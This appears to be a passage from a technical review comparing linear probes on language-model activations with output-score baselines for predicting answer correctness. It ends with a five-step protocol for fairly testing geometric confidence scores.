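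Sometimes a model's output scores contain information that its answer doesn't show, and this can be measured without access to the activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument it had not been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" separated them with an AUC of 0.887. This difference was positive for every conclusion but tended to be larger for valid ones, so subtracting a constant from it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

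In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the score difference was only 0.008. On the 82 trials that Qwen3-4B answered wrongly, a probe was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the answers were missing a little of the information, though 82 trials is a small sample.

Villuri and colleagues also tested models that wrote their own conclusions. For Qwen3-4B, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted whether the conclusions were correct with an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the activations. The model often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen in the text without a probe.

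Finding the right answer in a model's activations is also different from predicting whether the model will give it. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer (2026)*, probes on vision-language models identified the items in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

### What a fair test would need

These studies suggest how to test a geometric score on single answers:

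1. Fix the measure beforehand, including the layer, the token position, the classes and whether a high score should mean a right answer. Trying 30 layers and reporting the best one inflates the AUC.
2. Have the model produce its own answers, and mark them by a rule that does not depend on their style.
3. Split the data by question, so that all paraphrases and samples of one question stay together. Compute centroids and covariances from the training questions only.
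4. Score the same held-out trials with three baselines: the probability the model gave its answer, the entropy of its output (how evenly it spread probability over the possible answers), and a linear probe trained on the same labelled activations. Simple features of the question and the answer should be included too.
5. Combine the baselines into one prediction, add the geometric score, and measure the improvement on held-out questions. Report the AUC within each class or difficulty level as well as overall.

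Dissociated items, where the model answers wrongly even though its activation lies well inside the correct class's cloud, would be the hardest part of the test. A score based on class centroids will predict a correct answer for these items. Capacity had the same weakness when it stayed constant across good and bad prompts. A geometric score might therefore work better combined with the output probability than on its own.

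The test also needs many questions. If a model answers 76 percent of questions correctly and a score has an AUC of about 0.75, 100 questions are enough to estimate the AUC to within roughly 0.10, and 1,000 questions to within 0.03. The centroid score and the linear probe of Cho and colleagues differed by at most 0.02. Comparing two scores on the same questions reduces the noise, but detecting a difference that small could still take several thousand questions.
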